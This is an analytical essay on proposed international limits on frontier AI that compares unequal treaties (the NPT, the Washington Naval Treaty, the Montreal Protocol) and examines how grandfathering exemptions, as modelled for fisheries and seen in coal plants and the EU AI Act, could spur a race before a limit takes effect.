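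Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group as recommending a deal "between all major world powers", but under the plan two of them would make most of the decisions. 80,000 Hours says the agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the text, all others would join at some point as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth AI creates.

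These benefits could be worth a great deal, since the scenario has economies roughly doubling every year. But the observers could do little if the two big powers failed to deliver them. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for explaining at length how governments would see what every data centre is doing, but barely explaining who would decide what is allowed. The discussion of *AI 2040* on the forum LessWrong also includes doubts that democracies other than the United States would have any real influence.

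Other countries have more influence over AI than Astral Codex Ten suggests. It calls the offer to them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. But the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* argues that Europe and other middle powers could probably pool enough computing power to build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Countries like these could ask for votes before they joined, though poorer countries have less to bargain with.

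Some third countries would also risk being attacked. To keep the United States and China from breaking the deal, Plan A would let each destroy the other's new data centres. One way to make this possible without starting a war is to build them in other countries. In 80,000 Hours' example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. Mongolia would gain a valuable industry, but the data centres would be put there partly so that China could destroy them.

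If the deal failed, countries would have to destroy all the computing power they had built since it began, so that each went back to roughly what it had before. This is meant to stop a new race from going even faster than the old one. But if countries returned to their 2029 levels, the United States would keep its old data centres, while a country that built its first ones under the deal would lose them all. Latecomers would keep what they had learned from the published research, so they would not be quite as far behind as before. The leaders would still regain their old advantage in computing power, even if one of them had broken the deal.

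## Whether unequal treaties last

A latecomer that expected to fare worst if Plan A collapsed might refuse to sign, or sign and leave once it was strong enough. The positions described so far depend a good deal on how likely that is. Anyone who would let leaders keep more has to assume that latecomers will accept the arrangement for as long as the danger lasts. Supporters of one ceiling for everyone expect an unequal deal to collapse. Governments have tried neither kind of limit on AI, but they have signed unequal treaties on nuclear weapons, battleships and gases that damage the ozone layer, with very different results.

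### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT bans states from acquiring nuclear weapons unless they had tested one before the baseline date of 1 January 1967. Nye defended this inequality as safer for everyone. China first tested a bomb in October 1964 and so qualified by just over two years. India first tested a device in 1974 and could join only by dismantling its weapons.

According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the website of the UN's disarmament office, members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. In return for this and for giving up the bomb, the others received two promises:

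- Under Article IV, every member may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Members that can help should share equipment and knowledge, especially with developing countries.
- Under Article VI, all members will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no deadline and no penalty, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block any amendment that would add one. The other members had some leverage at first, because the treaty's initial term was 25 years, after which a majority could have extended it for only a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and got a stricter system of reviews every five years in return. After that, the nuclear-weapon states no longer needed anyone's vote to keep their position.

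Opposition to the treaty was wider at the start than it is now. In the UN General Assembly vote of June 1968, 4 countries voted against it and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France, according to a list published by the IAEA. Of these 25 countries, only India has still not joined. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 members, or 191 with North Korea. Besides India, only Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. South Africa dismantled the few bombs it had built and joined in 1991.

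North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 2003 it said it would leave the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It argued that its notice from 1993 still counted, even though it had suspended that notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. Lawyers have not settled whether North Korea is still a member, but it tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

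Nine countries have nuclear weapons or probably have them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well by that measure, but the measure is weak because Kennedy was warning of a danger rather than making a careful forecast.

### Critics of the NPT

India's best-known case against the treaty comes from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister at the time. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) defends the five nuclear tests India carried out that May. If nuclear weapons make the five permanent members of the UN Security Council safer, Singh asks, why would they be dangerous in India's hands? He objects that most of the rich world has either its own nuclear weapons or an ally's protection, while southern Asia and Africa have neither, and calls this "a sort of international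 nuclear apartheid". India would accept only disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone.

Singh puts much of the blame on the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Until then, he argues, the nuclear-weapon states' privilege was temporary, and India could live with being able to build a bomb without openly doing so. Once the privilege became permanent, in his view, India had no choice but to build nuclear weapons openly.

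The dates only partly support Singh's argument. India refused to sign in 1968 and tested a device in 1974, when the treaty's first term still had 21 years to run. Singh also gives reasons that have little to do with fairness, such as China's attack on India in 1962, Chinese help for Pakistan's nuclear programme, and the lack of any outside guarantee of India's security. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus that India needed the weapons for security and to a public "thirst for international recognition". The treaty's permanent extension may have influenced when India tested openly, but it cannot explain why India wanted the bomb in the first place.

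Another part of India's record supports Singh better. India was an original party to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, which apply the same rules to everyone. It declared a stock of chemical weapons in 1997 and finished destroying it in 2009. Giving up those weapons was a smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear ones, because they were worth much less to India, but India did accept a ban and inspectors when everyone else had to as well.

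Most countries that resent the inequality have protested without leaving the NPT. In 2017 many of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids every member to develop, test or possess such weapons. Its principle, according to ICAN Australia's *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty*, is that there can be "no safe hands" for them. By November 2026, 101 countries had signed or joined the treaty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons had.

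Opponents say the ban treaty could undermine the NPT, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. So far, nearly all of the ban treaty's members have stayed in both treaties. On 4 December they ended their first review conference with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The ban treaty has not removed any warheads, but more than half the world's countries have used it to record their objection.

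### The 2026 review conference

Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York for four weeks this year for the NPT review conference, but on 22 May the conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, gave up on an eight-page final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that one important reason was a sentence saying that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and complained that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection.

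This was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. Viet had warned beforehand that the treaty might lose its credibility if another conference failed, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous for this regime".

The NPT review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each got stuck on a single regional issue, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). In 2015 it was a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. The general inequality between the five nuclear-weapon states and the other members therefore did not cause these failures directly. The members' duties also stay the same when a conference fails to agree on a text. But disarmament is still one of the issues that divide them, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on from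 the 2026* (Khotcholava, 2026).

Iran's complaint does concern unequal treatment. Two countries with nuclear weapons, one of them outside the treaty, bombed sites in Iran, which had promised not to acquire such weapons. The United States and others reply that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. In November Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). If Iran left, it would be only the second member to do so in 56 years, but other governments might conclude that submitting to inspections had not protected Iran.

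### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and other large warships). EBSCO gives the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies.

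The ratio lowered Japan's and Britain's existing naval strength relative to the United States. By Japan's count, its fleet had been 70.5% as strong as the American one, and Britain's had been 147% as strong. The ratio reduced Japan to 60% and Britain to 100%.

The difference between 60% and 70% mattered a great deal to Japan because its navy had calculated that it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US navy's estimate was about the same, which was why the American delegates held out for 60%, according to the historian Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

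Japan still accepted, largely because Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, its navy minister and chief delegate, overruled the naval officers in his delegation. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford the race. He also obtained Article XIX, in which the three countries agreed not to build new fortifications on certain Pacific islands.

Without strong bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the bargain left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The Americans gave up little, because Congress would probably not have paid for such bases in peacetime.

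The limits on battleships worked for more than a decade, though all three countries turned to building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. In 1930 they met in London to limit smaller ships as well, and Japanese officers who had never accepted the ratio began to challenge it openly.

At the end of December 1934, Japan gave notice that it was ending the treaty, which required two years' notice and so lapsed at the end of 1936. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the "ratio system" and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew and that disarmament could rest only on voluntary agreements.

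Japan gave the treaty's inequality as its reason for abandoning it, but much else had changed since 1922. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. A government acting this way might well have abandoned an equal treaty too.

Leaving the treaty also did not make Japan equal. The American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the US navy by about 70%. The treaty had allowed Japan three fifths of the American tonnage, far more than it could maintain in an open race. Kato had understood this. Japan's later leaders either did not believe it or thought a humiliating ratio was worse than falling further behind.

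### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries had used most of them. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. Its use could rise in the meantime, as long as it stayed below that threshold. Americans were then using more than a kilogram each.

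This is close to the opposite of grandfathering, since the countries with little past use got the extra time. The concession was also potentially large. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people. If both had gone up to 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of world use in 1986.

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. Substitutes for CFCs were expensive, and most of the companies that made them were in rich countries. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that runs it, and a proposal needs a majority in each half to pass. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund was probably not their only reason, because members had also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed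 out.

Rich countries then brought their own deadline forward and stopped nearly all use by the start of 1996. China's use kept rising for part of the 1990s. Worldwide, use fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001, and developing countries had to stop by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. The grace period let some extra gas into the air, but it ended on schedule.

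There has been at least one serious breach. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced about half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China. Some Chinese companies had cheated even though China had accepted the rule and received money to follow it. The Chinese government sent inspectors to factories, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. The cheating was stopped because anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air.

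### Comparing the three treaties

| | NPT | Washington Naval Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date for the inequality | None | None for the ratio, but members could leave from the end of 1936 | About ten years after the rich countries' deadlines |
| What latecomers got | Help with nuclear energy, a promise of disarmament, and neighbours without bombs | A cap on the American fleet and no new bases near Japan | Extra time, money and half the votes on how to spend it |
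| Whether others could see breaches | Usually, through inspections | Yes, since battleships take years to build | Yes, through trade records and air samples |
| What latecomers wanted | Mostly security and electricity, but a few wanted the bomb | The ships, and equal rank | Refrigeration, with or without CFCs |
| Outcome | Still in force after 56 years, with one withdrawal | Lapsed after 14 years | Universal membership, and almost no legal use of CFCs |

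An unequal treaty can last without a set date for the inequality to end. The NPT has no such date and has outlived its original term by 31 years. But a date does seem to affect how much members resent the inequality. Developing countries under the Montreal Protocol knew when they would have to meet the same standard as everybody else. Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states can always say that the time for disarmament has not come, and many of the other members complain about this. A schedule of convergence for AI limits would be closer to the Montreal Protocol in this respect.

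Benefits for latecomers have clearly helped bring countries into treaties. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol soon after its Multilateral Fund was agreed, and Kato could point to Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty as a gain for Japan. But Japan later left that treaty despite the substantial benefits it received. Benefits may keep a country in only while its leaders value them more than whatever the treaty forbids.

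How easily breaches could be detected does not explain which treaties lasted. Battleships are about as easy to count as any weapon, yet the naval treaty was the first to end. Japan did not need to cheat, because it could withdraw by giving notice. The NPT survived even though IAEA inspectors missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspection makes a treaty easier to sign because it protects members from surprise, but it cannot make a dissatisfied member stay.

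The factor that best matches which treaties lasted is whether latecomers wanted the restricted technology itself or only its benefits. Countries wanted CFCs for uses such as refrigeration, and a refrigerator with another gas keeps food just as cold. Most countries without nuclear weapons wanted security and electricity, which they could have without a bomb. Japan's admirals, however, wanted the battleships themselves, and India eventually decided that there was no adequate substitute for having its own bomb.

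It is circular to argue that a country wanted the weapons themselves if the only evidence is its departure from the treaty. Japan's case avoids this problem because its navy had demanded 70% before anyone signed. India's does too, because it refused the NPT from the beginning. The evidence for North Korea is less clear, since it may have joined in 1985 without ever intending to comply.

### Fairness or pressure

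On a rival reading, the NPT has lasted because strong countries made it last, and it hardly mattered whether the others found it fair. Many of the countries most able to build a bomb are American allies protected by American nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 33 such "umbrella" states, 29 in Europe plus Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. In the 1970s the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to give up secret weapons programmes. Countries without a protector have faced sanctions, and Iran has also been bombed.

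The numbers only partly fit this reading. Besides the five nuclear-weapon states and the 33 umbrella states, there are about 150 members that nobody's nuclear weapons protect. But most of these countries could never have built a bomb, or never tried, so their membership is weak evidence about whether an unequal rule can hold back a country that wants what it forbids.

Costlow, of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly concludes from the Washington conference that arms control typically ratifies decisions states have already made. If that is right, a treaty's long life may show only that it required little of its members. The American promise not to fortify Guam and a small island state's promise never to build nuclear weapons are good examples of such undemanding commitments.

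Fairness probably still affects what countries will agree to beyond the minimum. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA asked members to accept more intrusive inspections. Brazil refused, and its 2008 national defence strategy made accepting further restrictions conditional on the nuclear-weapon states' progress towards disarmament. Brazil has kept its basic promise not to build a bomb, which fits the pressure reading, but the inequality has made the treaty harder to strengthen. That would be a serious weakness in an AI treaty, because governments would have to tighten its rules repeatedly as the technology improved.

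Three cases can't settle which reading is right. The treaties differ in subject, in the politics of their time and in how many countries were involved, and any of these differences might explain why one ended and two survived. Governments also signed all three. An unequal proposal that offended latecomers so much that talks never began would not appear in the table, so studying only signed treaties makes inequality look more acceptable than it is. Nobody knows how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the NPT, either. The cases are more useful for warning about particular terms than for calculating how long a treaty on AI would last.

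### What a limit on AI would have in common with them

Published comparisons of AI with nuclear technology mostly concern supply and inspection. Belfield notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than that for nuclear materials. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Frontier training also requires huge, expensive and visible sites. As long as both conditions hold, a large breach would be about as hard to hide as a battleship, and the few countries with chipmakers could put a lot of pressure on other countries.

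Belfield adds that the comparison would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. It is already weak for existing models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that countries cannot easily contain access to many AI models within their borders. Open-weight models, unlike warheads, can be downloaded within hours.

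Most proposals would offer latecomers access in return for holding back, much as Article IV did. Belfield's scheme would reward good regulation with advanced chips. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, is sceptical of such offers. It compares American AI policy with Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States, from the 1950s, shared reactors and training with countries that accepted its oversight. It describes that expertise as leased, and says the owner can end the lease. As a recent example, it reports that the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems and restored access at the end of June.

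Pakistan never joined the NPT, so its troubles with American sanctions don't show that members failed to get what Article IV promised. The essay's point about AI is stronger, because no treaty gives a Nigerian company or an Indian hospital any right to an American model. The Montreal fund is a better precedent than Article IV. If latecomers held half the seats on the body that decided who got chips and models, they would not have to rely on the leaders' goodwill.

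Like the halt in the MIRI draft, a limit on AI would probably end when developers met a safety condition rather than on a fixed date, which might arrive before the danger had passed. But if only the leaders could judge whether the condition had been met, latecomers would be in much the same position as non-nuclear NPT members waiting for disarmament.

Restricting a dangerous technology while sharing its benefits is harder with AI than with nuclear technology, because the uses of a general-purpose model are harder to separate. A country can run a nuclear power station without owning a bomb. The same equipment can enrich uranium for both, but inspectors can check that the uranium is not enriched enough for a weapon.

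Latecomers also want different things. According to the Carnegie Endowment, policy discussions in the Global South have focused more on what AI could do for development than on its dangers. Countries with that priority might settle for reliable access to AI, just as India accepted refrigerators without CFCs. Access would not satisfy governments that want their own systems.

Costlow's lesson suggests that a limit on AI would be harder to keep than the NPT. Nuclear weapons earn no money, and most countries had decided to do without them before they were asked to. Frontier AI could make its owners rich as well as powerful, and many more governments would build it if they could, so a treaty would have to restrain countries that have not already decided to do without it.

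China's position is closest to Japan's in 1921. It is strong enough to build what the treaty would limit, it is not far behind, and it wants both the systems and the rank that comes with them. China might accept a treaty that allowed it three fifths of the training compute allowed to the United States. Its reasons would be like Kato's: the race had become too expensive, and it got something valuable in exchange, such as an end to American controls on chips. But a later Chinese government might not feel bound by the bargain, and Chinese engineers would resent the ratio every time they had to cancel a project. One precedent from the 1930s is weak evidence, but both explanations of why the NPT has lasted also give reason to doubt that this treaty would. China would have reason to find the ratio unfair, and it has no American protection to lose.

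With most other countries, more would depend on whether Washington and Beijing acted together. Although the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, both sponsored the NPT and pressed their allies to sign, so a country that wanted a bomb could not easily play one against the other. Countries could do so more easily over AI. The Express Tribune essay reports that 29 countries have joined a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation as founding members. Xi announced the organisation in Shanghai in July as China's answer to the Global South. If the United States and its allies set an unequal limit without China, a latecomer that found American terms too harsh could turn to China instead.

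## Whether rewarding leaders speeds up the race beforehand

Grandfathering could speed up the race that a limit on AI is meant to slow, even before the limit is signed. Governments would probably spend months or years negotiating, and developers would go on training in the meantime. If each country could keep whatever it had on the baseline date, everyone near the frontier would have a reason to acquire more before then.

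### Producing more to earn rights

*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) models this problem for resources such as fish, groundwater and clean air. In the model, firms face no limits in the first period. In the second, the government may set a cap and hand out tradable rights. Under grandfathering, a firm gets more free rights the more it produced in the first period.

A firm that expects no such rule expands until its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, equals the price *p*. If each unit also earns *k* rights worth *v* each, the firm expands until

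marginal cost = *p* + *kv*.

Suppose fish sell for 10 a tonne and a fishing company's marginal cost equals its output in tonnes, so it is 5 at five tonnes and 14 at fourteen. Without the rule, the company catches 10 tonnes. If each tonne also earns 0.8 rights worth 5 each, it catches 14, since 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14. The company loses 8 selling the last four tonnes but earns rights worth 16 on them.

Suppose also that each tonne does 3 of damage to everyone else, because fewer fish are left to breed.

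| Catch | Profit from fish | Damage to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tonnes (best for everyone together) | 45.5 | 21 | 24.5 |
| 10 tonnes (no rule expected) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 14 tonnes (grandfathering expected) | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The table leaves out the value of the rights because, if their total number is fixed, whatever one company gains another loses. Until the cap takes effect, people are worse off than if nobody had mentioned a cap. Costello and Grainger find that this is almost always true under ordinary grandfathering. The harm can also continue after the cap takes effect, since a depleted fish stock takes years to recover.

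A firm that doubts the rule will come has less reason to expand. If it thinks the chance is one in two, it counts only half of *kv* and catches 12 tonnes. It also values the rights less if it has to wait for them.

To see how large the effect could be, Costello and Grainger simulated a market in fishing rights on the high seas, using 2018 satellite data on 4,898 vessels to estimate each one's productivity. When owners expect every tonne they catch to earn them rights worth $500, the simulated fish stock settles at 17.6 million tonnes instead of 32 million. Because fish are scarcer, the annual catch is also smaller, at 3.4 million tonnes instead of 4.8 million. In another version of the study, with 4,039 vessels, they estimate that expecting grandfathering halves welfare compared with no regulation.

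The simulation is based on real vessels, but the build-up is hypothetical. No such market exists on the high seas, and the simulation assumes that every owner is certain one will be created. There is less evidence of what firms have actually done. In the EU's carbon market, plants had to produce a minimum amount to qualify for free allowances, and Branger and colleagues (2015), whom Costello and Grainger cite, found that firms raised their output to reach it. The market's first allowances also depended on emissions between 2001 and 2004, after the EU had announced the policy. Costello and Grainger say only that this may have led firms to emit more.

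### A rush to train

A right to keep the best AI while nobody else may build anything like it could be worth far more than a right to catch fish, especially if a halt lasted for decades. Suppose that in the worked example, where both countries gain 14 points a year, governments announce that each may keep whatever it has in a year's time. If both speed up by 40%, as the fishing company did, the leader will score 119.6 instead of 114 and the latecomer 99.6 instead of 94. The gap will still be 20 points, but both will have more dangerous systems than they would have had otherwise.

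The 40% figure is only an illustration. Leading developers already have strong commercial reasons to hurry, and a company that uses every chip it can buy cannot train much more at short notice. It could still move chips from serving customers to training, or skip safety tests to finish in time.

A limit with a sharp threshold would make companies especially eager to rush in the last few months before it took effect. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a company halfway through a 10^26 FLOP training run would badly want to finish before then so that it could keep the model.

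Expected rights can also attract newcomers. In Costello and Grainger's model, weaker firms may start producing only because they expect free rights, although the effect is small in the fishing simulation. Similarly, a country might start a frontier AI programme mainly so that it has one to keep under an exemption. This is a problem for the argument that grandfathering is safer because it limits the number of holders, since the promise of an exemption could increase that number.

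### What owners do with an exemption

Once the limit takes effect, exempt owners' incentive shifts from building more to keeping what they have. The best-studied case is the exemption for old American coal plants. Since 1977, the New Source Review programme has in effect required new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. By official estimates, a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install.

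*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) compared exempt boilers with regulated ones. A simple comparison would mislead because exempt boilers are older and many faced other pollution rules, so the researchers adjusted for each boiler's age and size, the sulphur in its coal, growth in local electricity demand, and other state and federal rules. They had to build a dataset of the state rules, going back to 1970.

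The published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that the exemption lowered a boiler's yearly chance of retirement by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. Owners also ran exempt boilers for about 1,150 more hours a year. The retirement figures imply that about 1.6% of exempt boilers retired each year, compared with 4% without the exemption. If those rates stayed constant, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44% without the exemption.

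The cost to society is much less certain. The 2022 working paper found smaller effects on behaviour (1.5 percentage points and 787 hours) but estimated the damage from sulphur dioxide at $65 billion for 1998 alone. The 2025 paper estimates it at up to $2.5 billion a year. Both versions found that the exemption kept old boilers in use. Lawmakers in 1977 expected plants to last about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers active that year were still running in 2018.

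Exemptions don't always lead firms to keep old plants. Bialek and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Levinson of American printers and paint makers, which found no significant link between the exemption and the age of their facilities. Presumably firms keep an old plant for the exemption only when it saves them a lot of money.

AI models normally go out of date much faster than boilers, so an exemption for an old model soon stops mattering. But under a halt, existing models would keep their value, so owners would keep the exempt ones and probably run them more, since customers could not switch to anything newer.

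Owners may also spend heavily to keep exempt equipment running. By the late 1980s, the exempt plants of Duke Energy, an American utility, were often out of service. According to documents from a court case that Bialek and colleagues describe, the company replaced parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the entire unit. An AI developer could similarly rebuild an exempt model bit by bit and call each change maintenance. Scher and colleagues' limit on further training is easier to apply than a word like "modification", but a developer could still do many smaller training runs.

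### The cut-off dates in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a mild form of grandfathering. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance, as the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act* explains. One duty is to publish a summary of the data used to train the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of the older models may leave gaps in this summary if they explain why the information is missing or would be too burdensome to retrieve.

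When the European Union amended the act in 2026, it kept this rule but delayed the cut-off for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that sells such a system before the cut-off is exempt unless it later changes the design significantly. The cut-off moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

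The amendment also clarifies that once a company has lawfully sold a single copy in time, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a strong incentive to get one copy onto the market before the date and then avoid improving the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). This was just after the earlier cut-off for general-purpose models, and releasing it a week sooner would have given the company two more years to comply. The case is a small piece of evidence against the idea that developers rush to beat such dates.

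It is weak evidence, though, because the exemption was worth little. The duties concern documentation rather than whether a company may train a model, and the EU would not begin enforcing them until August 2026. In December 2025 Open Future complained that OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had all released new models without an adequate summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives the model's release date as 11 December 2025 but is itself dated 30 July 2026, just before enforcement was due to start. OpenAI seems to have cared more about when the EU could punish it than about when the duty began.

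OpenAI also didn't present its new models as updates of exempt ones. The summary for GPT-5.2 states that it is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states the same about that model. A developer would have more reason to stretch the definition if a new model were otherwise illegal.

One company's releases cannot show how the whole industry behaved. A better test would compare how many models developers released just before and just after the cut-off, adjusting for their usual release rate.

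### Whether talk of a freeze has changed training plans

The leading companies' public statements give no evidence of a rush. Anthropic has postponed a large training run, and both Amodei and Altman say their companies have slowed down. Companies could still be rushing in private, since one hurrying to beat a limit is unlikely to say so. But the statements do show that talk of danger can make developers slow down as well as speed up.

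The model also suggests there should be little rush so far, because neither the United States nor China has agreed to a global limit, let alone a baseline date. If the fishing company thought the chance of grandfathering was only 5%, it would catch 10.2 tonnes instead of 10, a difference too small to notice. The incentive to rush would grow as a treaty became more likely, and it would be strongest if negotiators had already promised that leaders could keep everything they had on the day of signing. The lack of a rush in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how developers would behave during serious talks.

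### A baseline date in the past

The simplest remedy is a cutoff date that has already passed. If only models that existed in August 2025 count, a model finished tomorrow earns nothing, and *k* is zero for all new training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff had likewise passed before governments voted on the text. For the same reason, Nash recommends in *Allocation and Uncertainty* that rights be based on activity from before the limits, and adds that people find it harder to adjust their behaviour when they are unsure what the law will be.

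Costello and Grainger doubt that basing rights on an earlier period still works. Markets in rights are now so common that users may have been expecting one for years and building up their claims all along. Governments also need records from the chosen period, which often don't exist.

The objection about expectations is weaker for AI. Some people called for a pause as early as 2023, but few developers could have expected a treaty that rewarded them for what they had in August 2025. The lack of records is a more serious problem. Anyone can look up when a company released a model, but a developer could claim that an unreleased one was older than it was, and inspectors would need reliable logs to disprove the claim.

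The bigger difficulty is what to do with everything built since the date. In the worked example, the leader would have to go from 100 back to about 81, and it would have to give up more with each month of negotiation. If governments let it keep the newer systems, the date would have no effect.

Negotiators could instead choose the day they announce the talks. Leaders could then keep nearly everything they had, and the date would already be in the past by the time a treaty was ready. This works only if developers believe the date won't move. The EU set a discouraging example when it delayed its cut-off for high-risk systems, by 16 months for some and two years for others. It had practical reasons, including the late arrival of technical standards, but a company that expects such delays may still build for the later date.

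### Rights that fade

Governments can also reduce *v*, the value of each right, by making it expire. But a right that lasts many years keeps much of its value, because people value the near future most. If a company counts each year's benefit as worth 10% less than the previous year's, the first ten years make up 65% of the value of a permanent right. The fishing company would still catch 12.6 tonnes if its rights expired after ten years, and about 10.8 if they expired after two.

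A short exemption would therefore do far more to prevent a rush than a ten-year one, and might still give hospitals and other users enough time to cover their transition costs. The EU has already used a very short one. It required companies whose systems generate images, text or sound to mark this output as artificial from August 2026, and gave those with systems already on the market four extra months.

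However, owners will try to make an exemption last. In *Grandfathering Coal*, a discussion published by the Environmental Law Institute, Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues (2016) disagree about whether the coal exemption was a mistake. Richard Revesz, a law professor, argues that the exemption gave owners a huge incentive to spend money protecting and extending it. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represented some of the ageing plants, replies that making every major polluter install controls in 1970 would have been politically impossible. Jack Lienke, who wrote a book with Revesz on the subject, answers that Congress did impose controls on existing polluters in the Clean Water Act two years later, though they were less strict than those on new polluters.

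Bumpers may be right that some exemption was necessary, but that does not explain why it had no end date. Congress relied on the plants wearing out, but model weights do not wear out, so an exemption in an AI treaty would need an end date.

### Rights not tied to possession

A third remedy is to stop rewarding past possession. If governments auction permits to train, or give every country an equal share, *k* is again zero and the fishing company in the example goes back to catching 10 tonnes. This removes the extra incentive but not the ordinary race, because 10 tonnes is still 3 tonnes above the best catch.

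Some last-minute rushes would happen even if they earned no one any rights. Costello and Grainger cite McDermott and colleagues (2019), who found that fishing in one area more than doubled after a government announced that it would become a marine reserve. The crews wanted to catch the fish before the area closed, not to earn rights. AI developers might likewise train as much as they could before a ban, because their engineers would keep the know-how even if the developers had to delete the models.

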